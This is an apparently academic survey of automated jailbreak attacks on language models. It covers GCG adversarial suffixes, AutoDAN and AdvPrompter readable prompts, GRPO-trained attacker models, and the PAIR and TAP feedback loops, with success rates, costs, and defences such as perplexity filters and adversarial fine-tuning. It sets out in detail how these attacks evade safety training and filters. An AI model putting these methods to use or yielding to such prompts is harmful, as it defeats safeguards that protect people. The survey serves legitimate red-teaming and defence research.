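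At each step, GCG keeps the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss sometimes rises. A full search of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put a search on two models at 513,000 model evaluations. They estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

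### One suffix for many requests and several models

To find a universal suffix $p$, the attacker adds up the losses:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{j}\sum_{m}\mathcal{L}_{j,m}(p),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{j,m}(p)$ is the loss of model $m$ on the opening for request $j$ when $p$ follows that request. Each step is the same as before, except that GCG adds up the gradients to make the shortlist and picks the candidate with the lowest total loss. A replacement that helps a lot with one request but hurts the others will usually lose to one that helps a little with all of them.

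Zou and colleagues limited the size of each gradient before adding them so that no single request would dominate the shortlist. They started with one request and added the next only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all the requests from the start. Gradients from different models can be added directly only if the models share a vocabulary, as the different sizes of Vicuna do.

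The table shows how well universal suffixes optimised on a single model worked on the 100 held-out requests. It also includes results on AdvBench's harmful strings, where Zou and colleagues searched for a separate prompt for each string.

| Test | Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal suffix, held-out requests | GCG | 98% | 84% |
| Universal suffix, held-out requests | AutoPrompt | 98% | 35% |
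| Exact harmful strings | GCG | 88% | 57% |
| Exact harmful strings | AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |

Both methods found universal suffixes that worked so well on Vicuna-7B that the results there don't show which method is better. Their results did differ on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on the harmful strings. The string results are the more trustworthy evidence that GCG searches better, because success is scored by exact match, which requires no judgement.

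Surprisingly, the universal suffix did better on Llama-2-7B-Chat than suffixes optimised for individual requests, which succeeded on only 56% of requests. Searches on a single request may get stuck more easily. The universal result has also been hard to reproduce. Paulus and colleagues later measured a success rate of only 1% for a universal GCG suffix on the same model.

For the transfer attacks, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They also joined the three into one long suffix. The best-known results count a request as a success if any of these four suffixes worked. By that rule, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2, which is about eight requests. (The running text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT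 models.)

The best rates for a single short suffix were lower, at 47.4% on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4 and 1.8% on Claude 2, and different suffixes did best on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The long suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the prompt and asked for clarification. Simply telling the models to start with "Sure, here's" succeeded only 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4, so the suffixes clearly had an effect beyond requesting that opening.

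GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target for transfer. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's responses, so a suffix that works on Vicuna has a better chance of working on GPT-3.5 than on an unrelated model. Claude's chat interface seemed to have a filter that blocked some prompts before they reached the model. Transfer success rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models was still going down slightly, probably because the suffix was overfitting to those models.

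### Results on newer models

Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Individual suffixes are easy to block, so running a new search on a newer model is a more useful test.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models with requests from AdvBench. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. On a separate set of coding requests, the rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%.

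Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to attack because a low loss is harder to find. But these three models come from three developers and differ in much more than size. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning, which often covers whether a response would be harmful, and this may let it switch to a refusal. The search was also much smaller than in 2023, with 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in total instead of 256,000, so the 4.0% is best read as the result of a weak attack.

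Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested an attack related to GCG, though not GCG itself. Like GCG, it tries to make the target begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". On requests from HarmBench, its success rate was 0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max and 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 95% on Qwen3-235B and 99% on DeepSeek-V3. They attribute the low rates to better safety training. However, the three resistant models have private weights, while anyone can download the other two. Closed services can also have filters around the model, which may explain some of the difference.

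None of these studies transferred GCG suffixes to a closed model from 2025 or 2026, so they don't show how well the 2023 transfer results would hold up now.

### Noise and the perplexity filter

An attack on an image classifier usually has to leave the picture looking normal to a person. GCG has no such limit. As Jain and colleagues point out, people don't normally check a chatbot's input, so an attacker gains little by hiding the attack. Most of the text in GCG's suffixes looks like noise, though parts of some suffixes make sense. Zou and colleagues found one fragment that resembled a garbled instruction to produce the target opening.

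Paulus and colleagues measured the perplexity of GCG suffixes with Llama-2-7B as the reference model and got averages from about 81,000 to 114,000. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only 32,000.

Such high perplexity makes the suffixes easy to detect. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so a long, fluent request can hide a short, strange suffix. They also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into stretches of 10 tokens and rejects it if any stretch exceeds the threshold. They set each threshold at the highest value found in any plain AdvBench request, so all of those requests passed. On five open models, both filters caught practically every GCG prompt.

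The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset, the simple filter rejected an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, with the latter ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. AdvBench's short, formulaic sentences may have made the thresholds too strict for more varied text. Jain and colleagues considered false alarms too frequent to simply block flagged prompts, and suggested sending them to another defence instead. One option is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 5%, the rate with no attack, but it also made answers to ordinary prompts worse.

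An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the search:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on fluent text. At $\alpha=0.1$, almost all of the prompts passed the simple filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the suffix worked about as well as no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised average success at this setting from 32% to 52%, and raised the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. GCG could not reliably find text that was both fluent and effective, though Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might.

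A year later, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) tested a more lenient filter, with a threshold that let 99.9% of normal text through. It adapted another token search to discard any candidate that would fail the filter, and reports that the attack still worked on Llama-2-7B. Defenders therefore face a tradeoff, because a stricter threshold leaves an attacker less room to search but blocks more of ordinary users' prompts.

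No perplexity threshold works well against readable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies attacks hidden in emails, reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one whose text was readable. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms because they naturally have high perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 out of 21 prompts. The prompts' perplexity already varied so much that any threshold would have led to many mistakes.

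Paulus and colleagues give the perplexity filter as one reason to look for readable suffixes. They compare their method, AdvPrompter, with the earlier AutoDAN, which builds a suffix from left to right and scores each possible token on how it affects the loss and how natural it is as the next word. AutoDAN's suffixes had average perplexities between about 13 and 430. New token searches of this kind are still appearing. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) presents one that is meant to produce coherent text and still works by lowering the loss on a target text. It reports success on 88% of 98 requests for Llama-3-8B.

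Making the suffix readable did not make the search faster. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, finding a universal suffix took an average of 5.6 hours with GCG and 6.0 hours with AutoDAN, and both methods had to start from scratch for every new suffix.

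## Training a model to write readable adversarial prompts

A readable attack has to make the target's agreeable opening likely and still look like ordinary text. Attackers usually combine the two aims in one quantity and minimise that. For a suffix $q$ of $T$ tokens placed after a request $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(q)+\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{ref}}(q_t\mid x,q_{1:t-1})\right).$$

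The target loss is the same one GCG minimises, computed on the opening "Sure, here is [request]". The term in brackets is the fluency loss. It is the suffix's average negative log-probability under a reference model, which equals the logarithm of the suffix's perplexity. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength the attacker gives up for fluency.

In an invented example, suffix A has a target loss of 0.2 and a fluency loss of 11.4 per token (a perplexity of about 89,000), while suffix B has a target loss of 0.6 and a fluency loss of 2.5 (a perplexity of about 12). If the fluency loss has a weight of 0, A has the lower total loss. With a weight of 0.1, A's total is 0.2 + 1.14 = 1.34 and B's is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, so B has the lower total, as it does for any weight above about 0.045. However, the target opening is less likely with B, at about 55% instead of 82%.

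### Searching for each readable suffix separately

Jain and colleagues added a fluency term to GCG with little success. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the order in which GCG edits a suffix, since changing a word near the start can make everything after it incoherent. AutoDAN avoids this by writing the suffix from left to right.

For each new position, AutoDAN gives every token in the vocabulary a rough score that combines its log-probability as the next token with a gradient estimate of its effect on the target loss. It keeps the 512 best and runs the target model on each to get the exact loss. It then samples one token, favouring those with good combined scores, and repeats the process at the same position until the same token ranks first twice, then moves to the next position.

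Because the two scores are added, the attack score has the most influence when many continuations would read naturally. After "San Fran", one continuation is so much more natural than the rest that the attack score can hardly change the outcome. After "in the", hundreds of words read well, and the attack score determines which one is chosen.

Zhu and colleagues used AutoDAN to build a universal suffix on the first 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on the next 25. It succeeded on 88.0% of the test requests on Vicuna-7B, averaged over five runs, with a perplexity of 12. GCG succeeded on 96.4% without a perplexity filter but failed completely with one. AutoDAN suffixes built on Vicuna-7B alone also transferred better, getting harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 66.1% of requests and from GPT-4 on 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. These rates come from keyword matching, which Zhu and colleagues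 found overstated success by 9 to 15% when they labelled 600 responses by hand.

Some of the suffixes moved the request into a fictional setting, or asked for the answer in a foreign language or as code. AutoDAN started from random tokens and was given no examples, but these suffixes resemble handwritten jailbreaks, probably because the fluency term confines the search to the kind of text people write.

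### How AdvPrompter learns from its own searches

AutoDAN searches from scratch for each request. AdvPrompter, the method of Paulus and colleagues, uses the results of its searches to train an attacker model that takes a request and generates a suffix for it, one token at a time. After training, the model can generate suffixes for new requests without any search. Unlike a universal suffix, each one can fit the subject and grammar of its request.

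Ordinary training, which adjusts the attacker model's weights directly to lower the combined loss, works badly here because the attacker gives the target a suffix made of discrete tokens, and gradients don't pass through them cleanly. Paulus and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps.

1. **Search.** For each request in a batch, the attacker model proposes 48 possible next tokens. The target model's output probabilities show how each would change the loss on the opening. The search keeps four partial suffixes at a time, extends each of them in this way up to 30 tokens, and returns the best.
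2. **Training.** The suffix goes into a store of up to 256 good examples, with preference for those that worked and had a low loss. The attacker model then trains on examples from the store, which makes it more likely to write such suffixes unaided.

The search also penalises suffixes to which the attacker model assigns very low probability, since these would be hard for the model to learn. Early in training, the search produces worse suffixes than AutoDAN because an untrained attacker model proposes poor tokens. The suffixes improve as the proposals do, and by the end of training they match or beat AutoDAN's.

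This grey-box search also tests fewer candidates than AutoDAN's. Paulus and colleagues count 48 per token against about 2,048, or about 40 times fewer. But with four partial suffixes, the search tests 192 per position, which is closer to 11 times fewer.

AdvPrompter's objective differs a little from the one above. It weights the first token of the opening by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. It also sums the fluency loss over the tokens instead of averaging it.

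The paper's formula multiplies the fluency loss by $\lambda$, which is set to 100 in the experiments, but Paulus and colleagues probably applied this weight to the target loss in practice. Under the published formula, choosing a token half as likely as another would add 69 to the total, probably more than the whole target loss, so the target would have almost no effect on the search. AutoDAN also uses a weight of 100, but applies it to the target term. Paulus and colleagues used 150 for Llama 2, the hardest model to attack, which makes sense if the extra weight went to the target loss.

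### What the training costs

Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a prompt in one to two seconds, while a search with GCG or AutoDAN takes over 20 minutes per request. The paper's claimed speed-up of about 800 times is roughly the ratio of these two figures and excludes training, which took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes on two GPUs for each 7-billion-parameter target.

Including those hours of training, AdvPrompter takes less total time than separate searches after 40 to 50 prompts, if the hardware is comparable. Once trained, it would take at most 35 minutes to generate ten prompts for each of 104 requests, while separate searches for 1,040 prompts would take about two weeks.

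GCG needs 5.6 hours to find a universal suffix, which the attacker can then add to any number of requests without further optimization. For a single attempt per request, this takes less time than training AdvPrompter. But finding ten different universal suffixes would take 56 hours. AdvPrompter saves time when the attacker wants many different prompts for the same target, but a new target normally requires a new training run.

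### Results on AdvBench in 2024

Paulus and colleagues split the 520 AdvBench requests into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained a separate attacker model for each target and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the success rates on the 104 test requests, as measured by keyword matching.

| Target model | ASR@10 | ASR@1 | Perplexity of the suffixes |
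|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100.0% | 80.3% | 7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% | 78.8% | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 54.3% | 41.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% | 33.4% | 12.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% | 19.5% | 15.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7% | 1.0% | 86.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm start | 46.1% | 12.5% | 158.8 |

Ordinary training barely worked on Llama 2. For the warm start, Paulus and colleagues first ran the search against Vicuna-13B, an easier target, and trained the attacker model on the results before switching to Llama 2. This raised the ASR@10 from about 8 of 104 requests to about 48. Ordinary training had apparently produced too few successful attacks for the attacker model to learn from.

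Much of AdvPrompter's success comes from repeated attempts. On Vicuna-7B, a universal AutoDAN suffix had an ASR@1 of 63.2%, nearly twice AdvPrompter's, but their ASR@10 was almost the same. Even the Llama-2-7B base model, with no attack training, succeeded more often with more attempts, so varied text helps regardless of what the attacker model has learned.

Near-duplicates weaken this test, as they do with SEMA's split. About 28 of the 104 test requests should have a near-identical partner among the 312 training requests. Keyword matching also counts some failed attacks as successes. With StrongREJECT, a stricter judge, the attack success rates on Vicuna-7B were 72.8% and 22.7%.

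### Is low perplexity the same as readable?

Paulus and colleagues call their suffixes human-readable based on perplexity and a list of examples. They don't report asking people to rate the suffixes. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand to check whether attacks succeeded, not whether a person would find the prompts normal.

Some of the published suffixes are ordinary phrases about style or setting. Others are strings of clock times, word limits and points to be awarded, and many break off mid-sentence at the 30-token limit. Such repetitive text can have low perplexity and still look wrong to a person who reads it after a request for a letter.

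Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. For GCG suffixes found on Vicuna-7B, Zhu and colleagues report an average of 287,884, while Paulus and colleagues report 91,473. For AutoDAN, the figures are 12 and 76. The suffixes came from separate runs, but the two groups also used different reference models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B respectively. A perplexity from one paper therefore can't be compared with a threshold from another.

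Text with lower perplexity is not always more natural. The ordinary user prompts that Zhu and colleagues collected had a median perplexity of 126, about ten times that of AutoDAN's prompts. People make typing errors, paste in fragments and change the subject.

The prompts were less fluent against Llama 2, which was harder to attack. Their average perplexity was 86.8, and it rose to 158.8 with the warm start that made the attack much more successful. Prompts at that level are still far below GCG's perplexity and would pass many filters, but the increase suggests that some of the gain came from making the prompts less readable.

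A readable suffix can also change the meaning of the request. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the suffix turned a request about bullying people online into one about recognising such abuse. The target gave harmless advice on prevention, but keyword matching counted the reply as a successful attack. In other examples, the suffix changed the request to one for a story, and the target wrote fiction about a hacker instead of the working program originally requested. These examples contradict the claim Paulus and colleagues make in their abstract that the suffixes leave the meaning of the instruction unchanged. The combined objective doesn't prevent such changes, since it rewards only an agreeable opening and fluent text.

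Das, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, define readability in a way closer to how a person would judge it. They want the added text to be short, look natural and make sense as a sentence on its own. They used AdvPrompter to turn unreadable suffixes into readable text, and switched it to nucleus sampling to get more varied results. This method draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. A sentence can meet all their conditions and still look odd next to the request, so a good test would show readers the whole prompt.

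### Training the target on the attacker's prompts

Defenders can also use fast generation. Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two target models, paired the prompts with refusals, and fine-tuned the target models on the pairs.

| Target model | ASR@6 before | ASR@6 after | ASR@1 before | ASR@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.8% | 3.8% | 43.3% | 0.9% |
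| Mistral-7B | 93.3% | 1.9% | 58.7% | 0.0% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests, a likely side effect of training on 2,000 refusals.

Paulus and colleagues measured the success rates after fine-tuning with the same attacker model that had produced the training prompts. When they trained it further against the fine-tuned targets, its success rate rose to about a third of what it had been against the original models. This higher rate gives a fairer estimate of the protection, because a real attacker would also adapt. They did not test the fine-tuned models against GCG, AutoDAN or handwritten jailbreaks, so the models may have learned to recognise little more than AdvPrompter's style.

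### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with PPO, a common algorithm for training chat models. The attacker model learned to jailbreak the target on a single request, but its attack success rate did not improve on the full training set. They suggest this was because the attacker had too many tokens to choose from at each step and too few suffixes worked.

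Many of the attackers of 2025 and 2026 use a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request the attacker model writes a group of attacks, and a judge gives each a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares every attack with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If four succeed, each success gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it gets 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

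These attackers can write a whole prompt in place of a suffix. They usually start from a chat model that already writes good prose, and a penalty for drifting away from that model does much of the work of the fluency term. For an attacker $\pi$ and its starting model $\pi_0$, the penalty is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log \pi_0(y)\right]-H(\pi).$$

The expectation is the average fluency loss of the attacker's prompts, with the starting model as the reference. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the attacker's output is more varied, so the penalty also discourages repetition.

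*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's AdvGRPO, which adds more detailed rewards. During training, GPT-4.1 scores whether the target's response is on topic and harmful or detailed, and separately scores whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, follows its assigned strategy and keeps to the original request. This addresses the changes of meaning that AdvPrompter's objective allowed, though a language model's judgment of coherence is still a proxy for a human reader's. A fixed check also scores the prompt zero if the attacker seems to be answering the harmful request itself, a common mistake in long conversations.

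Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on part of AdvBench and tested on a held-out quarter of it and on HarmBench. GPT-4.1 was the target in both training and testing. A separate classifier released with HarmBench judged the final results, so the attacker could not raise its test scores just by exploiting quirks of its training judge. All the attackers in this table are versions of Qwen2.5-14B.

| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
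|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one message | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| AdvGRPO, one message | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Untrained, up to five messages | 59.1% | 60.0% |
| AdvGRPO, up to five messages | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| *SEMA*, several messages | 92.5% | 84.5% |

Training more than tripled the attack success rate on AdvBench with a single message. With five messages, even the untrained model succeeded on more than half of the requests, because it could read each reply and try again. Willingness to help with an attack is not enough to make a model good at it, since models with their refusals removed made poor attackers. A Llama-3.1-8B modified in this way succeeded on only 14.1% of the AdvBench requests with one message.

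SEMA did slightly better than Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker on AdvBench and worse on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this as a sign that their attacker generalises better to unfamiliar requests. Part of SEMA's lead on AdvBench may come from having trained on the test requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the finished attacker model that SEMA's developers supplied, which had trained on most of their AdvBench test set unless the two groups happened to hold out the same requests.

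Bullwinkel and colleagues also alternated between training the attacker and training a target, Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike Paulus and colleagues, they tested the trained target on attacks from other sources. The attack success rate fell from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak prompts, and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, another set of harmful prompts. It fell less on DAN, a collection of handwritten role-play jailbreaks, from 39.3% to 24.0%. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the target answered also fell, from 99.2% to 88.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the target improved less on DAN because the attacks it trained on lacked variety.

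### Higher success with less variety

If the reward depends only on success, nothing in training pushes the attacker to try other methods once it has found one that works. This problem had already appeared in 2022, when one word came to dominate the questions generated by attackers that Perez and colleagues trained. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore rewards the attacker for differing from its past attempts.

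*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much variety an attacker's prompts lost during training. A Qwen2.5-14B attacker trained on 96 AdvBench requests with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while its opponent, Phi-4-mini, trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other AdvBench requests. Tava scored these against the original Phi-4-mini so that changes in the opponent would not affect the results.

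To measure variety, Tava turned each attack into a vector and took one minus the cosine similarity as the distance between two attacks. If $d_b$ is the average distance between attacks on request $b$, the share of variety that remains after training is

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

An attack diversity retention (ADR) of 1 means no change, and 0.6 means that the attacks on a request are on average 40% closer together than before. These are the results after 24 updates of the attacker:

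| Run | ADR | ADR for attacks of similar length | ASR@1 before | ASR@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The variety of the attacks fell by 37 to 39% while success rose steeply. Part of this drop occurred because attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by about 30%. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell.

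The success rates should be read with more caution than the diversity figures. The same HarmBench classifier supplied the reward and judged the results, so the attacker may have learned to elicit responses that the classifier mislabels, and no person checked the labels. With 26 requests, each one changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing interim results and never scored the held-out test requests.

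Runs 1 and 3 lost almost the same share of their variety by the vector measure, but run 1 relied much more on one strategy. In its last round of training, 79% of the successful attacks used a hypothetical or fictional framing. In run 3, the largest category made up only 32%, and three others made up between 17% and 30% each. A single measure of variety can fail to distinguish an attacker that uses several strategies with little variation in each from one that words a single strategy in many ways. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix would probably learn more from the first.

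*CoFiBreak* (2026) treats variety in strategy and variety in content as separate goals, with one reward for strategies that the rest of the GRPO group neglects and another for varied conversation content. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend rewarding variety in strategy, because two methods they tried for keeping an attacker's token choices varied had little effect. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place.

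Prior knowledge of jailbreaks also helps an attacker model. In *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), an attacker with this knowledge had an average success rate of 65.2%, compared with 55.9% for one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The attacker without prior knowledge also produced somewhat less varied attacks.

Attackers that succeed more often can also be more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that trained attackers with higher success rates also produced more varied successful attacks, though the untrained Qwen3-8B's were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. A poor training run can evidently leave an attacker both weak and repetitive. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar tasks, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

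Narrowing may do little to lower a score based on a few attempts. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points to a similar pattern in reasoning models, where reinforcement learning improves accuracy over a few attempts but the original models do better over many. Tava's attackers showed no such reversal at eight attempts. By the end of training, all three had succeeded on every request within eight attempts, so ASR@8 could no longer measure further change in the attacker.

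## Attacker models that revise prompts from feedback

AdvPrompter and the GRPO attackers need training before they become useful. An ordinary chat model can attack without any, provided it sees how the target answered and gets to try again. Most methods of this kind run the same loop:

1. An attacker model receives the request and a description of its task, and writes an adversarial prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
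3. A judge scores the answer.
4. If the score counts as a success, the search stops. Otherwise the attacker model reads the answer and the score, and writes a revised prompt. The search also stops when the budget runs out.

In symbols, for a request $x$ the attacker looks for a prompt $P$ such that

$$J(x,R)=1,\qquad R\sim T(P),$$

where $T$ is the target, $R$ its response and $J$ the judge. Unlike GCG and AdvPrompter, this loop needs only the text of the reply, so it works on a commercial chatbot. The judge can also read the whole response, which helps with targets that begin agreeably and then say nothing useful.

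### PAIR, the plain loop

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model revises its prompt based on feedback. The attacker keeps the whole history of its attempts and writes a short assessment of the last one before each revision. The target sees only the current prompt, as if each attempt started a new conversation.

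PAIR runs many short searches in parallel. In a 2024 revision of the paper, each request gets 30 streams of at most three attempts, or up to 90 queries to the target. The streams use three sets of attacker instructions, built around role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because most successes came on the first or second attempt, and attackers in very long conversations kept repeating themselves.

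On the 50 AdvBench requests without near-duplicates, PAIR succeeded 100% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 72% against Gemini-Pro, 62% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-3.5, but only 10% against Llama 2 and 6% against each of two Claude models. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 16.6 queries on average. On the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with a different attacker model, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, 48% against a newer GPT-4 and 0% against Claude 2.1.

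PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG, though how many fewer depends on how one counts GCG's queries. Chao and colleagues claim that PAIR is more than 250 times as efficient, which matches the 5,120 queries they list for GCG on AdvBench. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count about 256,000 GCG queries per request, which would make PAIR more than 10,000 times as efficient. A PAIR search against Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a GPU.

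PAIR's prompts are also harder to filter than GCG's. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, the same filter cut PAIR's success from 51% to 17%, so it can still block readable prompts.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with a single stream on 100 HarmBench requests, which allows a rough check of how much of its success comes from revising prompts and how much from simply trying again. Against Mistral-7B, the authority instructions succeeded on 24% of requests after one attempt and 69% after three. Three independent attempts at 24% each would succeed at most $1-0.76^3$, or 56%, of the time, and less if some requests are harder than others. The other two sets of instructions also beat the limits calculated this way on Mistral, so feedback probably helped.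 On Qwen3-0.6B, the results were within three points of the limits, two below and one above, which leaves the question open for that model.

PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna on JailbreakBench, it was 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a worse attacker. Removing the example prompts from Mixtral's instructions lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%, and removing the written assessments lowered it to 87%. The
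 second drop is hard to interpret because the full method scored 88% in one experiment and 93% in another.

### TAP, the loop with branches

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found two inefficiencies in PAIR. Its parallel streams all start with the same conversation, so many of their opening prompts use nearly identical strategies. Many prompts also drift away from the request, and after one drifts, the next is more likely to do so.

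Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) changes the loop in three ways. The attacker writes four revisions of each surviving prompt instead of one. A second model, the evaluator, saves queries by deleting revisions that stray from the original request before they are sent to the target. After the target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten prompts with the highest scores go on to the next round. The search stops when an answer scores 10 or after ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search over prompts, the same idea AdvPrompter applies to partial suffixes.

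In an example with invented numbers, ten prompts survive a round. The attacker writes 40 revisions, the evaluator deletes 15 as off topic, and the target answers the remaining 25. If no answer scores 10, the ten prompts with the highest-scoring answers continue, even if several are revisions of the same prompt.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on the same 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator.

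| Target model | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

The query counts here are averages over all requests, including failures, while Chao and colleagues averaged over successes only. PAIR failed on every Llama 2 request at an average of exactly 60 queries, so 60 must have been its limit in this comparison. Its failures on GPT-4 therefore used 60 queries each, so its average of 39.6 queries per GPT-4 request corresponds to an average of 26 per success.

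PAIR's lower query limit also affects its comparison with TAP, which could send up to 400 queries on a hard request. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged almost twice PAIR's limit, so that result doesn't show which method searches better. On the GPT models, TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries on average. This is better evidence that TAP searches better, though some of its extra successes may have come from long searches that PAIR was not allowed.

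Removing the branches lowered TAP's success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran the unbranched version 40 times per request and counted any success. Removing the off-topic check lowered success to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. Without the check, off-topic prompts can displace useful ones from all ten places. The tests used one target model and 50 requests, so the drop from 84% to 72% is a difference of six requests.

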